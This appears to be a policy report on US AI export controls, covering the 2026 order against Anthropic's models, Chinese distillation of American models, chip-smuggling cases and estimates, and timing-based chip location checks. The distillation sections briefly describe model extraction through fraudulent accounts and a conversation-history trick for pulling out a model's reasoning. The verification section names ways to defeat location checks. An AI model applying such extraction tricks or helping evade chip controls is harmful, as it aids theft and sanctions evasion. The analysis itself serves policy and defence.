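Both depend on treating the use of a model as an export. A customer sends Anthropic a question and gets back an answer, while the model stays on the company's servers. Export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, but BIS wrote in 2016 that "potential access" alone was not enough. The order also departed from the agency's older advice on cloud computing. Mayer Brown adds that the pending Remote Access Security Act suggests lawmakers thought BIS lacked power over remote access.

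The government's best reply is that users can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it enough questions. *Harvard Law Review* finds this unconvincing because engineers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside.

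On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 and exempted foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic from the order. It lifted the rest of the order on 30 June, and wider access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that, in return, Anthropic agreed to give federal agencies its models to test before release and to work with other companies on a common scale for rating jailbreaks.

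The government got that real change of conduct in less than three weeks. But Anthropic is an American company with federal contracts and a planned share sale. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that other developers now knew the agency had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate with the government's voluntary testing system. He also said the letter had not needed approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

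The order also hurt allied countries, which had no say in it. Woodward and Rogoyski note that allied companies and government bodies lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier given about 200 institutions in 15 countries a preview of Mythos so they could look for vulnerabilities. The order did not affect that preview but barred foreign institutions from using its successor. Even after the order ended, the US government had cleared Mythos 5 only for American organisations, and Anthropic still had to coordinate with the government over foreign partners.

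French and Dutch politicians from rival parties responded to the American order by calling for European control over AI, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). Few countries can afford to train a leading model, so Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that allies negotiate guarantees of access, share the cost of regional computing power and keep open-weight models in reserve. Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models, so the order, though meant to protect American national security, may give allies a reason to rely on Chinese models.

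R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* goes too far in arguing that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. Anthropic's servers were a very effective chokepoint, and the company shut off the models within hours. But it could not tell who was using them. The military-intelligence rule concerned users in a few hostile countries, the letter extended the ban to every foreign person, and Anthropic complied by cutting off Americans too. An order limited to accounts in those countries would have spared allies and most other customers, but a determined user could have got round it with a borrowed account or a false location.

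### Training on American models' answers

A Chinese developer can benefit from American computing power without obtaining a chip through distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a small case. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and made 10,750 bilingual examples to further train an Alibaba model. The American model generated each answer once, and the researchers could reuse it as often as they liked. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that military researchers have used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in similar ways.

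Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service. American companies and officials object to the scale and deception involved. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation.

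China had publicly called similar accusations groundless in April, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Administration Vows Crackdown on Chinese Companies 'Exploiting' AI Models*. In private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, AsiaOne reports. They made no concrete commitments.

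The two sides, each with an interest in the answer, also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Zhipu's experience partly supports the American view, since better defences against distillation reportedly helped delay its next large model. But in November Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it match models about three or four times as large. If that is right, engineering matters a great deal too. Distillation also can't copy all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for computing power. The evidence therefore better supports calling distillation an important factor than the main one.

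### Penalties for distillation

Most of the measures against distillation so far are technical. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic stopped users from altering the history of a conversation, a trick for extracting the model's reasoning, and separated its models more strictly from one another. By the middle of that month, the US government had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation.

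Congress may require the government to blacklist companies that steal American AI models. A U.S. House of Representatives committee approved the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) by 43 votes to none in April, according to *AI Distillation Attacks* by IAPS, a think tank. LegisLetter's *H.R. 8283* says the bill would give the government 180 days to start looking for offenders and require it to add those it identified to the Entity List, together with companies they own by half or more. The president could also block their property. Senators from both parties introduced the BLADE Act, which has a similar purpose, in August. In a separate memo, IAPS urged the government to consider sanctioning DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax under a 2022 law on intellectual-property theft.

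Adding a company to the Entity List would probably do little by itself to stop distillation. Zhipu had been on the list for almost two years when American safeguards reportedly helped to delay its model, which suggests that it was still relying on the outputs of American models. The list restricts exports, and BIS has traditionally not counted answering a question over the internet as an export. If the Treasury put a company on its blocking list, Anthropic would be barred from serving it at all. But a company that already uses false accounts would still hide its identity after being listed, so either measure would mostly hurt it in other ways, such as by making its banks and cloud suppliers wary of dealing with it.

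The penalties could also catch people nobody means to punish. Maldonado (2026) supports the House bill in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, but wants changes so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research. A university that trains a small model on a few thousand answers uses the same technique as a company that collects millions through fraudulent accounts. To spare the university, Congress will have to define the offence by the deception or the scale.

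## Finding and punishing evasion

Export law already defines the offence for chips, so the harder job is detecting violations. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes a researcher who says BIS has no reliable way to know where chips go after the first export.

### Where chips leave the lawful chain

Nvidia sells chips to companies that build them into servers, and a server may pass through a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a data centre. In an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology points out that each sale is another opportunity for smuggling. Most of the chips are also made outside the United States, where American investigators have little power to intervene.

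A front company can be anywhere in the supply chain. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, finds that in most of the alleged cases a little-known company orders and receives far more chips than it has any clear use for. A Bangkok company reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers, which would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity. All of Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts.

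Public records in China and Southeast Asia show a much smaller trade. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Trade data also showed 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Kondi thinks these counts almost certainly understate the problem, since they include only chips named in the documents.

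Some diverted chips go to Russia. AI Frontiers cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

Selling smuggled chips is legal in China, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). US investigators therefore have to catch smugglers before the chips arrive, or find someone outside China to prosecute afterwards.

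### The Megaspeed case

The history of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, shows how long a buyer that arouses suspicion can keep receiving chips, although no court has found that the company smuggled any.

In November 2023, three weeks after BIS announced the headquarters test, Megaspeed's new Singapore owner took over the company from a holding company that belonged to Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive. Nvidia then certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider, and Alibaba became its main customer. Grunewald cites reports that Alibaba also lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. From 2023 to November 2025, Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion. Renting them to Chinese companies was generally legal at the time.

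American investigators had been suspicious of Megaspeed since 2024, according to *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026). In February 2025, Singapore opened its own inquiry into possible false declarations about server purchases. In May, US investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "do not sell" list. McGuire reports that Megaspeed continued to receive chips from other Nvidia customers even after that. US officials later inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive, who left at the end of August.

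Late in 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, two of which said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but Grunewald notes that it has not said how many it found there.

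*Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. According to the article, Huang expressed regret and told the senators he believed that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. He reportedly added that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed because Nvidia's staff got the impression that Megaspeed did not want them to look at some of the boxes.

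Jensen Huang defended his earlier statements that there was no evidence of diversion, and said he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. But The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reports that he also said he had learned in 2025 that Megaspeed might be diverting them. McGuire thinks Huang gave evasive answers about how many chips went to Megaspeed.

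Five days later, US prosecutors officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling, apparently for the first time. Oreskovic (2026), in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, reports that they accused three men of diverting servers to China on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, some with ties to the Chinese military. The prosecutors did not accuse Nvidia or Huang of direct involvement.

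| Claim | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "do not sell" list in June 2025 | US government statement and Huang's testimony | Nvidia agrees |
| Megaspeed was really controlled from China | Its ownership history, reported loans from Alibaba, and directors reportedly based in China | Megaspeed denies evading US controls |
| About 50,000 of its chips were missing in late 2025 | Press reports of Nvidia's audit | Nvidia says it later found substantially all of them |
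| Three men sent servers to China for Megaspeed and its customers | Criminal charges, with no verdict yet | Megaspeed denies smuggling |
| Nvidia ignored warning signs | Megaspeed's lack of cash, customers and experience when Nvidia certified it | Huang says Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them |

Nvidia's account of the audit and the prosecutors' charges could both be correct. The charges concern servers that the defendants allegedly bought on Megaspeed's behalf, and Nvidia may not have counted the chips in those servers.

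### Who has been prosecuted

The main American conviction came from an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025, and the court unsealed the case in December. The Department of Justice said Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. CyberScoop put the number of chips at over 7,000, but Epoch AI, citing the plea agreement, counts only 1,776 as having reached China. The Dallas Express reported that authorities seized more than $50 million in hardware and cash, and that Hsu faced up to ten years in prison.

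| Case | Quantity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, Texas | At least $160 million of chips, including failed exports | Guilty pleas from Hsu and the company |
| Two businessmen in the same operation | Not stated separately | Arrested and charged in 2025 |
| US server maker, New York court | About $2.5 billion of servers sent to an intermediary | Charges in March 2026, extended in December |
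| Planned shipments through Thailand | Millions of dollars of chips | Three people charged |
| Singapore fraud case | $390 million of servers | Three people charged in 2025, at least one of whom denies the charges |

Arnold & Porter (2025), a law firm, identifies the two businessmen as the head of a Virginia IT company and the owner of a New York technology company. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* covers the Thai case, in which the defendants allegedly sought the chips from a California hardware company.

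The server-maker case is by far the largest. One defendant, Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founded the American server company Super Micro, though the indictment does not name it. Another was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the first charges, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Prosecutors allege that most of the $2.5 billion worth of servers went on to China, but Epoch AI notes that the March indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of them there. The December charges added a Chinese national who allegedly financed purchases for Megaspeed and its customers.

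These cases mostly affect people who live, travel or own property where American or Singaporean authorities can act against them, so a buyer in Shanghai has much less to fear. Prosecution is also slow compared with a chip's useful life. American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and brought the first related charges in December 2026. By then, any chips that had reached China could have been training models for more than a year.

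### Estimates of the number smuggled

The best-known early estimate comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The report put the number of chips smuggled to China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. Its model simulated two routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers and re-export them. In the other, cloud companies in third countries act as fronts, buy in bulk and send some of their chips to China. The estimate is a range because the model repeatedly drew plausible values for unknowns such as the number of fronts and the size of their orders.

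As a rough check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claims implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS considered the data patchy and probably unreliable.

In April 2026 Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s to China by the end of 2025. Its 90 percent range was 290,000 to 1.6 million. It built two estimates and blended them, giving more weight to the first:

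- **Chips leaving lawful supply chains.** Epoch AI added up the allegations in court filings and news reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total for claims that might be false and shipments that might not have arrived, then increased it for smuggling that nobody had detected. The median was about 530,000.
- **Chips on sale in China.** It multiplied the estimated number of sellers by the number of chips each sold, then added an allowance for buyers who do not use such sellers. The median was about 700,000.

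| Estimate | What it covers | Middle figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Chips smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | H100-equivalents, 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | H100-equivalents, 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China, produced the second estimate by extending the CNAS model to 2025. The gap between the CNAS and Epoch AI estimates looks larger than it is because Epoch AI covers an extra year and counts a B200 as more than two H100s. For 2024 alone, Epoch AI's median is 169,000 chips, only about a fifth higher than CNAS's.

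The uncertainty within each estimate is much larger, and most of it comes from not knowing how much smuggling goes undetected. If 150,000 of the H100-equivalents in the known allegations really reached China, and investigators and journalists have detected 80 percent of all smuggling, the total is about 190,000. At 25 percent it is 600,000, and at 10 percent it is 1.5 million. Epoch AI uses a median detection rate of about 25 percent, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but acknowledges that the evidence can't determine the true rate.

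The other method is no more certain. Epoch AI assumes that 38 to 150 sellers were active in 2024 and each sold 204 to 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the two low figures gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the two high ones gives 1.8 million. The two methods also draw on some of the same news reports, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent counts would be.

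The known allegations are also concentrated, with the server-maker and Megaspeed cases making up about 90 percent of Epoch AI's total for diverted or missing chips. Epoch AI treated the cases as separate because Megaspeed did not seem to be the intermediary in the server-maker case. The December charges link the two, so some chips may have been counted twice.

Trade statistics can help detect smuggling even when no one is caught. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the price Indosat paid for its Jakarta racks, the difference would buy about 74,000 Blackwell chips.

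Nanos and colleagues, of SemiAnalysis, think many more chips have reached China. They say the restricted Nvidia chips there have a combined power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is roughly 1.1 million H100s. They point out that China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China. A Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figure, because China records where a product was made and Taiwan records where it was sent.

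The trade category also includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China. Nanos and colleagues reply that shipments linked to Indonesia and Malaysia average $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, and that only AI servers cost that much. But some AI servers are legal too. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s entered China under licence after December 2025. At eight chips to a $400,000 server, they would account for about $2 billion of the $11 billion or more that Nanos and colleagues attribute to 2026. The trade data therefore suggest large-scale diversion, but they can't show how many of the servers were illegal. SemiAnalysis sells its more detailed data, so outsiders can't easily check the 1.5-gigawatt figure.

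### Investigators, sellers and informants

BIS finds diversion through trade and licensing records, intelligence, tips from companies, voluntary self-disclosures and visits to foreign buyers. On these visits, called end-use checks, officials check whether the goods are where the buyer said they would be. The visits require the host government's cooperation. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments they consider high-risk.

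BIS is small for this work. Its whole budget in 2025 was $191 million, and the White House asked Congress for $313 million for the following year. CNAS calculated that smugglers had probably made $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while BIS had $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls, which also cover weapons parts for Russia and thousands of other goods. Feldgoise thinks that stopping all smuggling is impossible and that the realistic goal is to find and break up large networks.

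BIS therefore relies on sellers to recognise suspicious customers. Its May 2025 guidance lists warning signs, such as a buyer that won't identify its headquarters or a data centre that can't show it has enough power and cooling for the chips it orders. Anyone who compared the $2.5 billion order in Thailand with the country's electricity supply for data centres should have questioned whether there was enough power for the chips.

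Sellers lose revenue when they refuse a customer, and they may not know who the final customer is. Huang testified that diversion probably came from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer". McGuire calls the Megaspeed affair a "massive compliance failure" inside Nvidia and says it shows the risk of leaving enforcement to private companies. CNAS suggested that BIS require companies to notify it of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip, so that investigators could at least trace each chip's reported path.

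Wilful violations of export law carry up to 20 years in prison, and the maximum civil fine is usually twice the value of the transaction. A smuggler who bought $100 million of servers and resold them in China for $150 million, a markup at the lower end of what Epoch AI reports, would make $50 million and risk a fine of up to $200 million. Counting only the fine, smuggling is profitable on average if the chance of having to pay it is below 25 percent. Prison and the seizure of goods add to the deterrent, but only for people the authorities can catch.

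Rewards for informants could improve the odds of catching violators. CNAS recommends a programme like the US Securities and Exchange Commission's, which pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has awarded more than $2.2 billion since 2011. The reward on a $200 million fine would be $20 million to $60 million, enough to tempt a broker or an accountant to report an employer. Senators from both parties introduced a bill for such a programme in April 2025. CNAS would also let private people sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty. Neither measure helps much when the violator has no assets that the US can seize.

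### Checking a chip's location by network delay

A chip could help prove where it is. Feldgoise says that only two of the methods CSET reviewed were accurate, secure, repeatable and verifiable: physical inspections, and checks that time a signal's trip to the chip and back. In the more than 10 million scenarios CSET simulated, inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than the timing checks.

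The check starts when a trusted server at a known location sends a random number to the chip. The chip signs the number with a secret cryptographic key and returns it. The signature shows which chip has answered, and the server measures how long the reply took. No signal travels faster than light, so

*d* ≤ *c* × *t* ÷ 2,

where *d* is the distance to the chip, *c* is the speed of light (about 300,000 kilometres a second) and *t* is the time for the round trip. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so if the whole route is fibre, the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres.

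Delays from busy networks, indirect cables and the chip's own processing make a chip look farther away than it is, but nothing can make it look closer as long as the key stays secret. If a server in Singapore checks a chip that is supposed to be across the strait in Johor, a reply within 2 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 300 kilometres. If someone has moved the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, the reply must take at least 17 milliseconds, or 26 through fibre.

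A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location than a quick one, because the chip may be in Shenzhen or may be in Johor on a congested network. Officials can repeat the test, use several servers or send an inspector. Servers near China's border need faster replies to rule out a Chinese location. Hanoi is roughly 150 kilometres from China, so a server there would need a reply within about 1 millisecond.

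IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* finds this method less precise than satellite positioning but harder to fake, and judges that chipmakers could introduce it cheaply through software. The main weakness is the secret key. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that designers should aim to make tampering detectable, because making hardware impossible to break into is unrealistic. A smuggler can also keep a chip off the network, leaving its failure to respond as the only sign that something is wrong.

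When the check finds a chip in China, US officials can't retrieve it. But they learn which chip it is, and its sales records may lead them to an exporter or reseller they can prosecute.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's objections

Congress may make such checks compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version in March 2026. Negotiators were considering it for the annual defence bill in mid-November, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026).

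The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer abroad. As far as practicable, the mechanism would have to show reliably whether someone had diverted the chip. Timed signals are one option, but the department could accept periodic audits instead. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that an operator could prepare for regular audits, and argues that inspectors should arrive at random or at very short notice. Rehman also considers the deadlines too long, but they are upper limits, and Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes several kinds of checks that could be ready in about a year.

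The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Huang then told the Senate that Nvidia had already deployed a tool called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. His statement makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible, though a voluntary tool for cooperative customers is easier to build than one that resists a determined smuggler.

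Nvidia's public objection has been mainly about security. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that chips should have no kill switches or back doors, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. That is a serious argument against hardware that lets an outsider switch a chip off, but it applies much less to a timing check, which only needs the chip to sign a random number and doesn't reveal what the chip is computing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says the method protects privacy and does not enable government surveillance. But the check does reveal roughly where a customer's hardware is, and a foreign government may dislike that.

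Another objection is that a chip's location is hard to interpret without context. Tech Policy Press points out that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. But a chip that should be in Singapore and turns up in Shenzhen is suspicious whoever is using it.

Supporters also argue that the checks would help American companies sell more chips, because BIS could approve exports that it would otherwise refuse for fear of diversion. BIS could test that argument without waiting for Congress by approving licences more readily for exports to Malaysia and the other four newly restricted countries when the buyer agrees to regular location checks. But those checks would cover only new shipments, not the hundreds of thousands of chips that may already be in China.

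## Measuring whether the controls slowed the target

A control can slow its target even if it leaks. To know by how much, analysts would have to compare China's AI industry with the one it would have built if the United States had never restricted chips, which nobody can observe. The AI policy researcher Lennart Heim told TIME that "the best metrics are the numbers we don't have."

The simplest substitute is to compare China's lag behind American models before and after the first controls in October 2022. In August 2022, Tsinghua University and Zhipu released GLM-130B, which they reported did better on a range of English tests than OpenAI's GPT-3, then more than two years old. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average. The gap appears to have shrunk after the controls, more likely because Chinese companies put far more money and people into language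 models after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and could study the open-weight models that Meta and others published, than because the controls sped China up.

A control's effect should be easiest to see in what it directly restricts. A chip rule restricts the supply of chips, which in turn affects the models that developers can train and sell. Each step adds causes other than the control, so the evidence on chips is firmer than the evidence on models.

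### How much computing power China has

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count every chip that Chinese companies can use, including those they rent abroad, up to roughly the end of 2025. It converts each type of chip into H100-equivalents by comparing the chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers with the H100's.

| Source of supply | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
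| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

The figures for lawful and Chinese-made chips come largely from company accounts and shipment reports. The other two come from simulations, and a single news story can change them. The median estimate for chips smuggled in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after reports of the $2.5 billion server-maker case appeared.

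A colleague at ChinaTalk started instead from the computing power needed to train and serve China's models and also arrived at about 2.8 million, but ChinaTalk is confident in the figure only to within an order of magnitude. A reader pointed ChinaTalk to another rough check, a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If officials measured that on 16-bit numbers, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, not far from the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counts inside China.

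Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the US share of the AI computing power installed since 2022 at 72 percent and China's at about 10 percent, including the chips China makes itself. The estimate relies on customs records, which are informative because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. According to Yam News's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026), the US share of new computing power rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, and China holds 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number. Since China has about 10 percent of the computing power but 18 percent of the chips, its average chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

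These counts differ in what they cover. ChinaTalk's total is about 14 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading designers had produced, or 9 percent without the rented chips, which are in other countries. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* excludes smuggled chips from its Chinese figures. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its count of verified Chinese systems as a lower bound because little information about them is public.

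One large purchase allows a rough estimate of the controls' effect. Between late 2023 and April 2025, Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, the chip Nvidia designed to fit under the threshold. By ChinaTalk's measure, these add only 224,000 H100-equivalents. If the companies had bought 1.5 million H100s instead, China's total would have been about 4.1 million H100-equivalents rather than 2.8 million. But an H100 costs roughly twice as much, so the same money would have bought about 750,000 and brought the total to 3.4 million. On these assumptions, the restriction reduced China's potential computing power by between a sixth and a third.

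Even that is probably too high as a net figure. If H100s had been freely on sale, Chinese companies would have smuggled fewer chips and bought fewer from Huawei. The H20 also runs trained models better than its arithmetic speed suggests. But while Nvidia was short of supply, every H100 sold to China would have left one fewer for an American customer, so the ratio between the two countries' totals might have changed more than China's total.

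The controls also kept changing, which makes it harder to identify a single effect. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) calculate in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the latest easing reduced the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. The change matches the step from the H20 to the H200. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the January 2026 rule could permit exports of up to a million chips, which would add more than a third to ChinaTalk's total. By one estimate, however, only about 40,000 H200s had entered China under licence by late 2026.

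### What Huawei can make

Chinese-made chips could eventually make foreign controls irrelevant. Huawei is the largest producer, and Epoch AI has modelled its output in detail.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents in 2026 | 880,000 | 23 million |
| 4-bit operations per second, Ascend 950 and B300 | 2,000 trillion | 13,500 trillion |

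Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each does roughly a seventh of the work of an Nvidia chip, so Huawei's total computing output in 2026 is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Its best chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

Memory limits the number of chips Huawei can make. Before the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks of it, which Epoch AI expects them to use up in 2026. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips that year, about 430,000 depend on the stockpile and on memory smuggled in 2025. Another 80,000 use memory smuggled more recently, and 750,000 use a slower kind of memory instead. Only about 240,000 contain high-bandwidth memory made in China. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its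 output could stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's until 2028.

Even the 240,000 figure may be optimistic. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making high-bandwidth memory in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own without naming the source.

Manufacturing defects limit the size of each chip. In the simplest model, defects fall at random across a silicon wafer, and the share of dies with none is

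yield = e^(−*D* × *A*),

where *D* is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre and *A* is the area of the die. Take an illustrative *D* of 0.2. A die of 665 mm², the size Huawei used in its 910C, would then come out clean 26 percent of the time, and one of 400 mm² 45 percent of the time. Huawei went from the larger size to the smaller one for the Ascend 950. Epoch AI thinks poor yields are the likely reason, because TSMC had made many of the earlier dies and Huawei now depends much more on SMIC, China's leading foundry. SMIC can't buy extreme ultraviolet machines, and its best process in mass production packs transistors half as densely as the TSMC process Nvidia is moving to.

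This is the most direct evidence that the controls work as intended, since Huawei is short of exactly what the United States and its allies withhold. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations) reaches the same conclusion from the companies' published plans, and projects that the best American chips will go from five times as powerful as Huawei's to seventeen times as powerful by 2027.

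Comparing chips by peak arithmetic somewhat overstates Nvidia's lead. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for the version of Huawei's Ascend 950 with fast memory and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, Huawei offers less than a third as much arithmetic per dollar but the same memory bandwidth per dollar, which matters more for some of the work of running models. Huawei also connects many more chips into one system, although it hasn't published the figures outsiders need to judge how well those systems perform. Huawei's large data centres remain small by American standards. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that the site, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

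### How far Chinese models trail

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. China's lag is the time between the first American model to reach a given score and the first Chinese model to match it. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 every model at the top of the index has been American and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, and by seven on average.

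Government testers got a similar answer in 2026. In April, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the frontier. In July, CAISI judged that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had probably been the most capable open-weight model at its release but was still behind the leading American models. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls, so it is reassuring that an outside research group reached a similar result.

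Other figures make the gap look almost closed. According to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026), Stanford University's annual AI Index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. In July, Moonshot AI published 35 benchmark results for its Kimi K3 model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 12 on which Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and 30 on which it beat the earlier Claude Opus 4.8.

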